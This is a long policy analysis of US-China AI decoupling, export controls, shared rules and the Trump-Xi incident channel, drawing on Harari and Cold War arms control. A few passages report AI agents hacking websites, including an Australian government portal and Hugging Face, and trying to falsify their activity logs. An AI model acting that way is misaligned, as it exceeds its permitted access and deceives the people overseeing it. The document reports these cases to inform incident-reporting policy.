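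Eventually, the money may build the factories that China lacks. A Chinese government adviser told the Straits Times he saw the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* likewise warns that the rule could strengthen Huawei as a rival to Nvidia. The evidence for this is mixed. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027. Huawei announced this in September, so the November rule can't be the cause, although four years of earlier controls might be.

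Beijing threatened countermeasures but held back. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which goes into chips and military equipment. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Each country can still hurt the other by cutting off supplies, so both have reason to be careful and to stop depending on those supplies.

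### Models

China requires chatbots and similar public AI services to pass a security review, and their answers must stay within the state's political limits. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. In October 2026 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry objected, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

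Both countries have strong models of their own, so foreign models are easier to replace than foreign chips. The American models are better, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that their lead, now three to six months, could grow to about nine, partly because American developers have become better at preventing distillation. But open-weight models still cross the border, and the November rule removed a control on exporting model weights that the Biden administration had introduced but nobody had enforced.

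A small company can switch AI models in a few days, but a hospital that has adapted a model to its records, trained its staff and obtained a regulator's approval could take years. Countries therefore find it harder to switch models the longer they use them, even though the model files are easy to replace.

### Data rules and standards

Laws that China passed in 2021 require companies to get official approval before sending many kinds of important data abroad. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' health, genetic and location data to China and five other countries. International companies respond by keeping separate databases, often with separate staff. If the two governments later relaxed their rules, the companies would still have to combine records that different teams had collected in different formats.

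Standards are technical agreements that let products from different makers work together. They set, for example, how chips connect or how software marks a picture as AI-made. They can outlast the reasons for adopting them by a century or more. In the 1840s Russia chose a wider railway gauge than most of Europe, so freight crossing from Belarus into Poland still has to change wheels or wagons. AI standards haven't split like this yet. American and Chinese experts still work on common ones in a committee of the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

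### Competing exporters

The US government also wants other countries to build on American technology. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. The government can support approved packages with loans and diplomacy. A complete package is convenient for a country with few engineers, but one that works well as a whole is hard to replace part by part.

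In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure supplies for AI, from minerals to finished data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed early in 2026.

Joining Pax Silica doesn't guarantee reliable access to American chips. The November rule lists Singapore, a member, among the countries with a high risk of diverting chips to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for many shipments to the Emirates, and that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for the "authorized" status that would spare them disruption. Pax Silica looks like a bloc, but its members still depend on separate bargains with Washington, which is how Nexon and Wright describe an empire.

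China competes with cheap open AI models, Huawei equipment and a proposal for a world AI organisation. In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a third exporter, the European Union. In her account, the United States takes a market-driven approach to regulation and trusts companies, China takes a state-driven approach and uses technology for growth and political control, and the European Union takes a rights-driven approach that protects citizens from both companies and the state. The American approach spreads through American companies, and the Chinese one through infrastructure that China builds abroad. European rules spread because global companies often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe.

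Bradford's scheme helps explain why blocs that share rules may not match blocs that share suppliers. Europe, for example, writes its own laws but runs much of its AI on American chips and cloud services. The scheme is dated in one respect, because a government that decides which foreigners may rent which chips is no longer leaving technology to the market.

### What middle powers can do

A country that is neither the United States nor China can join one side, buy from both, or make something that both need. It can also pool money and computing power with similar countries.

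Malaysia earned money from both sides by filling data centres with American chips and renting them to Chinese companies. After the rule, operators that had bought chips for this purpose lost the customers they had counted on. Nvidia's distributors reportedly refused to supply anyone who rented computing power to Chinese businesses, even in amounts the rule allows. Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same article says Washington may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

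Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026) predicts that American pressure will push Asian countries towards Chinese chips. These countries may well want to switch, but Chinese makers can't even supply Tencent, so the pressure will probably work until Chinese production grows.

Mixing layers from different countries is more promising. A government can run an open Chinese or French model on American chips in its own data centre, under its own laws. This works as long as models run well on chips from any country, and it would become harder if Chinese developers optimised their models only for Chinese chips.

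Dutch chipmaking machines, made by ASML, and South Korean high-bandwidth memory are difficult to replace. This gives both countries influence but also attracts pressure. For example, the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would push the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on sales to China. Countries without such a product could negotiate for chips together so that a supplier couldn't play them off against each other, but they would have to agree on who gets the chips first.

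### What separation would cost

Economists have estimated the cost of technological separation by comparing a model of today's economy with one in which countries trade and share knowledge less. In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Cerdeiro and colleagues (2021) estimated losses of about 5% of GDP for many economies. Góes and Bekkers (2022), at the World Trade Organization, modelled a world split into an eastern and a western bloc and assumed that countries learn from the goods they import, so less trade also means fewer new ideas. A 2023 IMF discussion note, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, collected a wider range of estimates.

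| Study | What it assumes | Estimated long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2021 | Barriers to high-tech trade, and less knowledge crossing borders | About 5% of GDP for many economies |
| Góes and Bekkers, 2022 | Two blocs, with ideas spreading through trade | More than 10% of welfare in the worst-hit regions |
| IMF note, 2023, trade only | Mild to severe fragmentation | 0.2% to 7% of world output |
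| IMF note, 2023, with technological decoupling | Severe fragmentation of trade and technology | 8% to 12% of output in some countries |

These are lasting reductions in the level of output rather than losses that repeat every year. A 5% loss would set an economy growing at 3% a year back by about 21 months, and a 12% loss would set it back by more than four years. Góes and Bekkers find that poorer regions lose most, because they have the most to learn from richer ones. When their model leaves out the spread of ideas, the losses are much smaller.

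None of these studies is specifically about AI. Being cut off from the best systems could cost a country more than they suggest if AI becomes a main source of growth, or less if open models keep crossing the border, because ideas would still spread when chips did not. The studies also leave out any security gains, which are usually the reason a government gives for separating.

### Whether the two sides would stop understanding each other

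In *Nexus*, Harari fears that the web, which connected people, could give way to the cocoon, in which each network encloses its users in their own reality. He considers this worse than lost income. People who learnt about the world from different AI systems might disagree about basic questions, such as whether someone's online identity matters as much as their physical body. One society might give AI systems legal rights while another treated them as equipment. If the second shut down a few thousand AI systems as routine maintenance, the first might see it as a massacre.

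There is some evidence that AI systems differ by region. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) asked models from several regions to describe controversial political figures. Western and Chinese models judged the same people differently, and the language of the question also affected the answer. These results don't show that the people who use the models are growing apart.

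Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone changed little, as most students didn't look for political news. When the researchers also rewarded some of them for reading foreign news for a few months, these students kept reading it after the rewards stopped, and their knowledge and political opinions changed. Separate networks seem to shape what people believe, but these students could understand the outside world once they had a reason to look at it.

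Germany, which was divided for more than forty years, offers a longer test. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification, East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people, and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. Separation had changed people's values, but they could still talk to each other. AI could have a stronger effect than state television, since it can talk to each person privately for hours a day. But it also translates almost instantly, which makes it easier for people to understand each other if their governments let them. So far, the evidence gives more reason to fear that people in different blocs will mistrust each other than that they will be unable to understand each other.

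### The case for separate systems

Some separation would be useful. A country with its own AI stack can apply its own laws to it and doesn't risk a foreign government turning it off in an evening, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Having several independent systems also makes it harder for one government or company to control everyone.

Variety protects against accidents too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. China was largely unaffected because few Chinese organisations used the software. If the whole world relied on a single AI model, a hidden flaw in it could do far more damage.

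But a country doesn't need a hostile bloc to get these benefits. CrowdStrike's update also didn't affect computers running Linux, which are used in the same offices as Windows machines. Two suppliers in an open market provide variety without a curtain, as long as neither can push the other out. A curtain may even provide less variety than it seems to, because Chinese models distilled from American ones can copy their mistakes, and everyone inside each bloc might depend on the same few suppliers.

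### Why walled fortresses are seldom friendly

Harari objected that friendly fortresses would have no common rules for settling their disputes. AI gives them more ways to fight. In *Nexus* he argues that a digital cold war could be less stable than the nuclear one. A state that has hidden malicious code in its rival's missile systems may hope to disable the missiles and escape retaliation. The rival, unsure whether its missiles still work, may be tempted to use them early.

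Separate technology could also make it more tempting for countries to attack each other. If two countries use the same cloud company, an attack on its data centres hurts both, but if each has its own, the attacker loses much less.

Trade hasn't always kept the peace. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. The political scientist Dale Copeland explains such cases in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that trade encourages peace while a country expects it to continue, but that a dependent country may fight if it expects to lose access to something vital. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off supplies in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

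If Copeland is right, the most dangerous time is while the blocs are still forming, when one side depends on goods it expects to lose. China is in roughly that position with advanced chips, and it claims Taiwan, which makes many of them, as its own territory. China's restraint in November 2026 also fits the theory, because its leaders still expected to gain from trade with the United States and had minerals to bargain with.

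### Rules across the Iron Curtain

The American and Soviet blocs were more separate than the United States and China are now. They had different economies and different computers, and they traded very little with each other. From 1949 Western governments coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which kept advanced machine tools and computers away from the Soviet bloc for over forty years.

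The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on some rules despite their rivalry. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, they set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In 1972 they limited missile defences and the number of long-range missile launchers, and agreed on how their warships should behave near each other at sea. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each agreement dealt with a specific danger, and none required shared values, a common market or an end to export controls.

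The agreements also had serious weaknesses. After the test ban, both sides kept testing underground. When they limited missile launchers, they fitted several warheads to each missile, and by the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. The treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered the programme.

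AI changes faster than missiles did, which would make it harder to limit. The talks that produced the 1972 limits took two and a half years, and missile launchers changed little in that time. A frontier model can be out of date in six months. Rival AI blocs would find it easier to agree on things that change slowly, such as keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, than on what the latest model is allowed to do.

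## Which rules would have to be shared and which left to each nation

The Cold War agreements show that rivals can share a few rules and remain rivals, but governments still have to choose which rules to share. Harari's model is the football World Cup. At Davos he pointed out that France and Croatia can't play each other unless they accept the same rules, however loyal their supporters are. The laws of football fix the number of players and what counts as a foul, but each country picks its own coach and decides how to teach its children to play.

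In *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari extends his World Cup comparison to performance-enhancing drugs, which all the teams give up because the tournament would otherwise turn into a contest between biochemists. He thinks states should likewise agree to limit dangerous technologies, such as autonomous weapons and manipulative algorithms, and he sees this as self-preservation more than altruism.

The drug ban is much harder to keep than the other rules. A team gains nothing by secretly following its own offside rule, since the referee will apply the usual one, but it might gain a lot by secretly taking drugs. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. With the same numbers as in the AI race, doping gains a team 1 point whatever the other team does. If testers catch a cheat with probability *p*, and a ban takes away *F* points, doping stops being worthwhile once *pF* is more than 1. If a ban takes away 10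 points, testers only need to catch slightly more than one cheat in ten.

### How Russia got round the testers

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, writes a common code for sport but leaves much of the testing to national agencies and to laboratories it accredits. In Russia, the state used these bodies to hide doping.

In 2016 the Canadian lawyer Richard McLaren, who investigated the scheme for WADA, reported that more than 1,000 Russian athletes in over 30 sports had taken part in or benefited from it. When the Moscow laboratory found a banned drug, it informed the sports ministry. If the ministry wanted to protect the athlete, the laboratory recorded the sample as clean. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff passed samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night while foreign experts were in the building. Officers of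 the FSB, the Russian security service, opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had given months earlier.

Insiders, rather than routine testing, exposed the scheme. The runner Yuliya Stepanova and her husband Vitaly, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, described the doping to a German broadcaster in 2014. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory, revealed the Sochi operation after he fled to the United States. WADA later demanded the laboratory's data and found that somebody had altered it. In 2019 it imposed four years of sanctions, which a court later halved. More than 300 Russians still competed at the Tokyo Olympics, without their flag or anthem.

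A state that controls its own laboratory brings *p* close to zero for its own athletes, while *p* stays high for everyone else's. The cheat then gets 4 and its honest opponent gets 0, whereas without a ban both would dope and get 1 each. A government could do the same with AI. If the agency that tests its models answers to the ministry responsible for winning the race, officials will be tempted to record a dangerous model as safe. A shared limit therefore needs at least one check that the suspected country doesn't run.

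### Where AI is unlike football

A state would have more to fear from a rival that cheated in an AI race than a team does in sport, because a state that lost to a rival with a decisive advantage might never get another chance. France, by contrast, lost the World Cup final in 2006 and won the tournament in 2018.

FIFA, football's governing body, can also expel a team. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it suspended the Russian team, which Poland had already refused to play. Russia then missed the World Cup. But a country expelled from an AI agreement would keep its chips and engineers and could race harder than before.

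States competing over AI have a stronger reason than football teams to agree on limits. A team that dopes a player may win a match unfairly, but it cannot destroy the other teams, whereas a reckless AI laboratory could harm even countries that never joined the race. That danger also gives states less reason to feel safe once they have agreed.

### A test for common rules

Every common rule limits each nation's freedom, so there should be a reason why national laws aren't enough. The countries affected by a cross-border harm can sometimes settle it among themselves, without a global rule. If Austria stops dumping waste in the Danube, Hungary gets cleaner water whatever Brazil does. A global rule becomes necessary when a state's precautions don't protect it because another state is free not to take them. If Austria bans a dangerous kind of AI research and Brazil allows it, Austrians still face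 the danger and have also given up the research.

The rule must also leave domestic political systems alone, or too few states will accept it. A one-party state, a monarchy and a democracy can all forbid developers to release a system that copies itself onto other people's computers, but not all of them have an elected parliament that could supervise developers.

This last condition would exclude some rules that people badly need. Harari said at Davos that all humans, including elites, had an interest in preventing "digital dictatorships", and imagined North Koreans wearing bracelets that reveal their anger during the leader's speeches. A ban on such bracelets would protect North Koreans, but it would require the dictatorship to give up a means of staying in power. States that want such protections would have to pursue them separately, through human rights law or limits on what they sell.

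The table applies the three conditions to several kinds of rule.

| Subject of the rule | Harm crosses borders | A freer rival undercuts a careful state | Leaves domestic politics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous training runs | Yes | Yes, though less if the careful state leads | Yes |
| AI in nuclear launch decisions | Yes | Mainly if the state fears a disarming first strike | Yes |
| AI in other military decisions | Yes | Yes, because machines decide faster | Yes |
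| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes, if only one side reports | Mostly |
| Speech | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Labour policy | Partly, through trade | Partly | No |

#### Training runs

Dangerous training runs meet all three conditions, since a system that escapes human control can reach computers anywhere. This has already happened on a small scale. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

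The shared rules would have to specify which training runs count as dangerous. Computing power is the easiest measure, but a fixed limit goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take an eighth as many two years later, which could put it well under a limit that once covered it. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit or define danger by what a model can do. Each nation could still decide whether its laboratories are public or private, which agency licenses them, and how to punish offenders.

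#### Military decisions

A country with missile submarines at sea can wait for a human decision on nuclear weapons, because an enemy can't destroy all of the submarines in a first strike. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of such decisions without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. The Soviet Union had been less confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system that could pass on the order to fire if an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts officers still had to act on it. Even a country that would never automate its own launches benefits from a shared rule, because its safety depends on how its rivals make launch decisions.

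Outside nuclear forces, states give up more by requiring human approval for AI decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). An army that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't. Some weapons already have to act too quickly for a person to approve each step. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can shoot down incoming missiles by itself once sailors have switched it on. A workable rule would have to allow such defences but still restrict an AI system that plans and starts an attack.

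#### Incident reporting

The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Within six months, states adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Governments may also conceal AI incidents that spread across borders. A duty to report them has to apply to both rivals, because a country that reports alone reveals its weaknesses and learns nothing about the other's. This duty need not change how either country is governed, though a secretive government will find it harder to accept than an open one.

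#### Speech and work

The American constitution protects most of the political speech that China bars from chatbots, so a common rule on such speech would make one of the two countries give up a central part of its system. If foreign chatbots undercut China's law, China can block them without American consent. A few narrower rules could still be shared. Nearly every state already bans sexual images of children, and states could adopt a common technical mark for AI-made pictures without agreeing on which pictures people may publish.

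Harari would extend global rules to work. At Davos he hoped they would reduce inequality and make sure that AI benefits Mexican textile workers as well as American software engineers. A common labour policy is a poor remedy for the Mexican workers' problem, even though the problem comes partly from abroad. Governments disagree deeply about unions, taxes and welfare, and each can retrain its workers or shorten the working week whatever its rivals do. High taxes on automation might drive some companies abroad, so a common minimum could help. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15% and left each government to decide how to spend the money.

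The test can cover some questions of fairness, though poorer countries might suspect that it covers only what rich countries fear, such as runaway systems. If Kenya asked a foreign company to pay for medical records and Ghana gave its own away, the company would go to Ghana. Kenya would lose by charging alone, and a common minimum price would leave both political systems as they are. A rule against data colonialism could therefore pass the test, at least among countries that supply data.

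### A different way to sort the issues

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Claire Dennis and co-authors, 2024) uses four factors to judge which parts of AI governance states should handle together. Two resemble the conditions above: harm that crosses borders, and regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. The other two are uneven capacity to govern, since some states lack the experts to do it alone, and interoperability, the need for different countries' systems and rules to work together.

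They applied these factors to nine policy areas and found the strongest case for international work in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, ways of showing where content came from, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management procedures. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution, and bias reduction.

Both approaches favour shared incident reporting and shared checks on dangerous models, but they differ on why states should cooperate. Uneven capacity is a good reason for a rich country to lend testers to a poor one, but not for binding both to the same limit. Regulatory arbitrage is also a narrower problem than undercutting, because a rival can overtake a careful state even if no company moves abroad. The nine areas leave out military decisions and jobs, and the four factors don't require a rule to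 stay out of domestic politics. Staying out of domestic politics matters much more for an agreement between the United States and China than for one between France and Canada.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China have begun with talks and incident reporting. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they set a date for the dialogue and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

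*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical texts from the two governments. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council announced the same. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI".

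Even this small difference led to two accounts of what the leaders had agreed. The White House said they had agreed to use the new term, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name doesn't affect anyone's safety, but conflicting accounts of a military promise could be dangerous.

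### What officials say the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account doesn't mention military use, the September dialogue or the incident channel.

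US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC the next day, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Bessent gave more than one version, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The broadest wording would cover a decision to move a supply truck, while the narrowest would cover only the start of a large attack.

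Also on 20 November, Trump, who had rejected "globalist regulation" of AI at the summit, told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

| Commitment | Official texts | Officials' spoken accounts |
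|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Bessent expects the sides to share methods of testing models |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Bessent calls it a way to alert each other to serious incidents |
| Keeping AI under human control | Chinese account, 19 November | Xi also said this at the White House in September |
| Human involvement in major military action | None | Bessent, 20 November |
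| Joint guardrails | None | Trump, 20 November |

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise had a firmer basis than the understanding Bessent described, because the White House published it the same day. Bessent's version covers far more kinds of military action, but Chinese officials could deny it without contradicting anything their government has published. It would still be wrong to dismiss his account. If he had invented the understanding, Beijing could easily have said so, and its own call for human control is at least consistent with what he described.

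### What would trigger a notification

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other. The experts VOA interviewed before the Shenzhen meeting had different ideas:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country.
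- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes deliberate attacks with AI as well as accidents during research. She thinks that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

If an American AI agent accidentally accessed a Chinese ministry's files and damaged nothing, Washington would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. Yet Beijing might mistake such an intrusion for espionage.

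The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks offer a model. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing an event if at least two of four conditions are met: the effect on health is serious, the event is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. For AI, the conditions could be that the harm is serious, the system exceeded its instructions, it reached computers abroad, or another government might mistake the incident for an attack. The imagined intrusion into the Chinese ministry would meet the last three without causing serious harm.

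A deadline is useful only if the government knows what has happened. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Triolo therefore thinks each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two governments agree on a threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, so a warning could arrive well after a crisis had started.

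The warning also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A country that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident. The sender could offer the agents' activity logs as evidence, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs, according to VOA. Without better evidence, the channel would work best for warnings that a government sends before the other side has noticed the intrusion, since an attacker would rarely reveal its own operation.

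The channel also leaves out third countries. Australia, whose data portal an OpenAI agent breached, isn't a party to it.

### Who would answer the call

Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told the news agency AFP that the real questions are how the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". He has good reason to ask, because American officials have struggled to reach their Chinese counterparts in past crises. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

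Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a permanent body that builds on the experience of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some use in attending. The maritime talks did last, but Beijing cancelled a round in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Regular meetings would at least let technical staff get to know each other before a crisis, even if political leaders sometimes suspended them.

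### How much a human has to do

Bessent's account also leaves open what it means for a human to be involved. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether it would be enough for a commander to approve a whole operation, or whether somebody would have to confirm every strike. An officer who had to approve 300 AI-proposed targets in an hour would have 12 seconds for each. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless clear limits keep certain decisions with people.

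In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Petrov had a little time and another source of information. An officer who sees only the AI system's conclusion has neither, but would still satisfy Bessent's wording.

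Bessent said the understanding between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". His claim is more plausible for nuclear weapons than for drones or cyberattacks, where a few seconds can decide the result and each side will worry that the other has secretly removed human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the rule would work as of 28 November.

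### The missing rule on training

None of these commitments limits the training of dangerous systems, although such a limit meets all the conditions for a common rule. Chan told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any limit on the race harder to accept.

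Bessent's plan for the dialogue might make a later agreement easier. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If American and Chinese testers used the same test for, say, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers, their governments could use the results to define which systems are forbidden.

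## Whether national loyalty can support common rules

A government that agreed to limit training runs would have to defend the limit to citizens whose first loyalty is to their own country. Harari thinks this loyalty is itself a reason to accept common rules. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Patriots want their compatriots to be safe.
2. No nation can prevent certain dangers by itself, including nuclear war, ecological collapse and runaway AI.
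3. Patriots should therefore accept common rules against those dangers.

The first premise rests on Harari's view that nationalism means loving compatriots rather than hating foreigners. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), he says that he doesn't know most of Israel's ten million people, yet nationalism leads such strangers to pay for one another's schools and hospitals. Most patriots do love their compatriots in this way, but many also want their country to be ahead of others. They might reject a rule that made everyone safer if it kept their country in second place.

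Harari supports the second premise in *Nexus*, arguing that good national laws can't protect a country from AI developed elsewhere. A foreign AI system could flood the country with fake news, fake money and fake people until its citizens trusted nobody. A 2017 essay in the New Statesman makes the same point about nuclear weapons with a question to zealous nationalists: could their nation protect even itself from nuclear destruction without international cooperation?

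If both premises are true and the rules would work, a patriot should prefer a world where every country obeys them to one where none does. But that doesn't give the patriot's own country a reason to obey, because it may do better still by cheating while the others obey, as in the payoff table for the AI race. A patriot could, without contradiction, campaign for a treaty and then urge the government to cheat on it.

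Patriotism is a better basis for rules against runaway AI than for rules against AI weapons, because the temptation to cheat depends on who would suffer. If an American laboratory secretly trained a system that escaped control, Americans would be among the victims, so an American patriot has a reason to obey even if nobody would find out. But if the United States secretly kept autonomous weapons that its rivals had given up, most of the danger would fall on the rivals.

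Harari recognised this difficulty in 2018, writing that every country will claim to be one of the good guys and build the weapon anyway because it can't trust the others. His remedy was for Americans and Chinese to trust each other as much as the French and Germans do. If the Germans promised that they had no secret laboratory for killer robots under the Bavarian Alps, he wrote, the French would probably believe them. But France and Germany built that trust over decades in the same alliance and common market, and the United States and China would need AI rules long before they trusted each other that much.

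### How Harari's position changed

In a 2012 version of *Sapiens* quoted by One World Trust, Harari wrote that nationalism was fast losing ground and that more and more people saw all of humankind as the source of political authority. So he wondered whether a single global government might be simpler, since Swedes, Indonesians and Nigerians deserve the same human rights. Later versions have different text.

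By 2018 he no longer expected nations to fade, but he wanted people to transfer some of their loyalty to humanity. He argued that people are naturally loyal to about 100 relatives and friends, and that nationalism had extended this loyalty to 100 million strangers. Extending it to 8 billion should be less daunting, he reasoned, because that would multiply the group by only 80, whereas nationalism had multiplied it by a million.

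The comparison leaves out how nations did this. When Italy unified in 1861, probably no more than a tenth of its people spoke Italian. Schools, military service and wars made them Italians over several generations, but humanity has no common school system or army. Harari hoped that shared dangers could replace a foreign enemy, but AI doesn't threaten everyone equally, and some countries stand to gain from it.

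In an interview on the subtitling site Amara, Harari gives an older example. Many tribes lived along the Yellow River, and none could control its floods because each held only a short stretch of it. They eventually merged into the Chinese nation. But conquest played a large part in that merger, with the state of Qin defeating the last of its rivals in 221 BC, so the example is better evidence of what an empire can do than of what voluntary cooperation can.

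At Davos in 2020, Harari argued that good nationalists had to be globalists too, because they couldn't protect their compatriots without cooperating with foreigners. He no longer asked people to transfer any loyalty. In interviews that One World Trust quotes, he also said that democracy depends on national feeling, since people who feel no shared fate with their fellow citizens have no reason to accept losing an election. *Nexus* keeps to a modest version of globalism, with some common rules and only occasional priority for humanity. By 2026 he was defending national loyalty more warmly. He told Klein that liberals had concentrated on liberty and equality and forgotten fraternity. He also said that people can owe something to all of humanity while owing more to their own nation, as they do to their families.

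These changes require less of voters, which makes common rules easier to defend to them. But they also remove one reason to keep the rules. Someone loyal to humanity might object to their own government cheating even if the country gained by it, while a patriot may need to be convinced that cheating doesn't benefit the country.

### Whether states need a government above them

Federalists think separate states will keep cheating until there is a further layer of government. Harari says countries can advance their national interests and cooperate with each other without contradiction. One World Trust replies that this is like telling a player in a prisoner's dilemma that self-interest doesn't conflict with cooperating with the other prisoner. It says that whether they conflict depends on how the incentives are set up, and it takes three decades of weak action on carbon emissions as a sign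 that they are set up badly.

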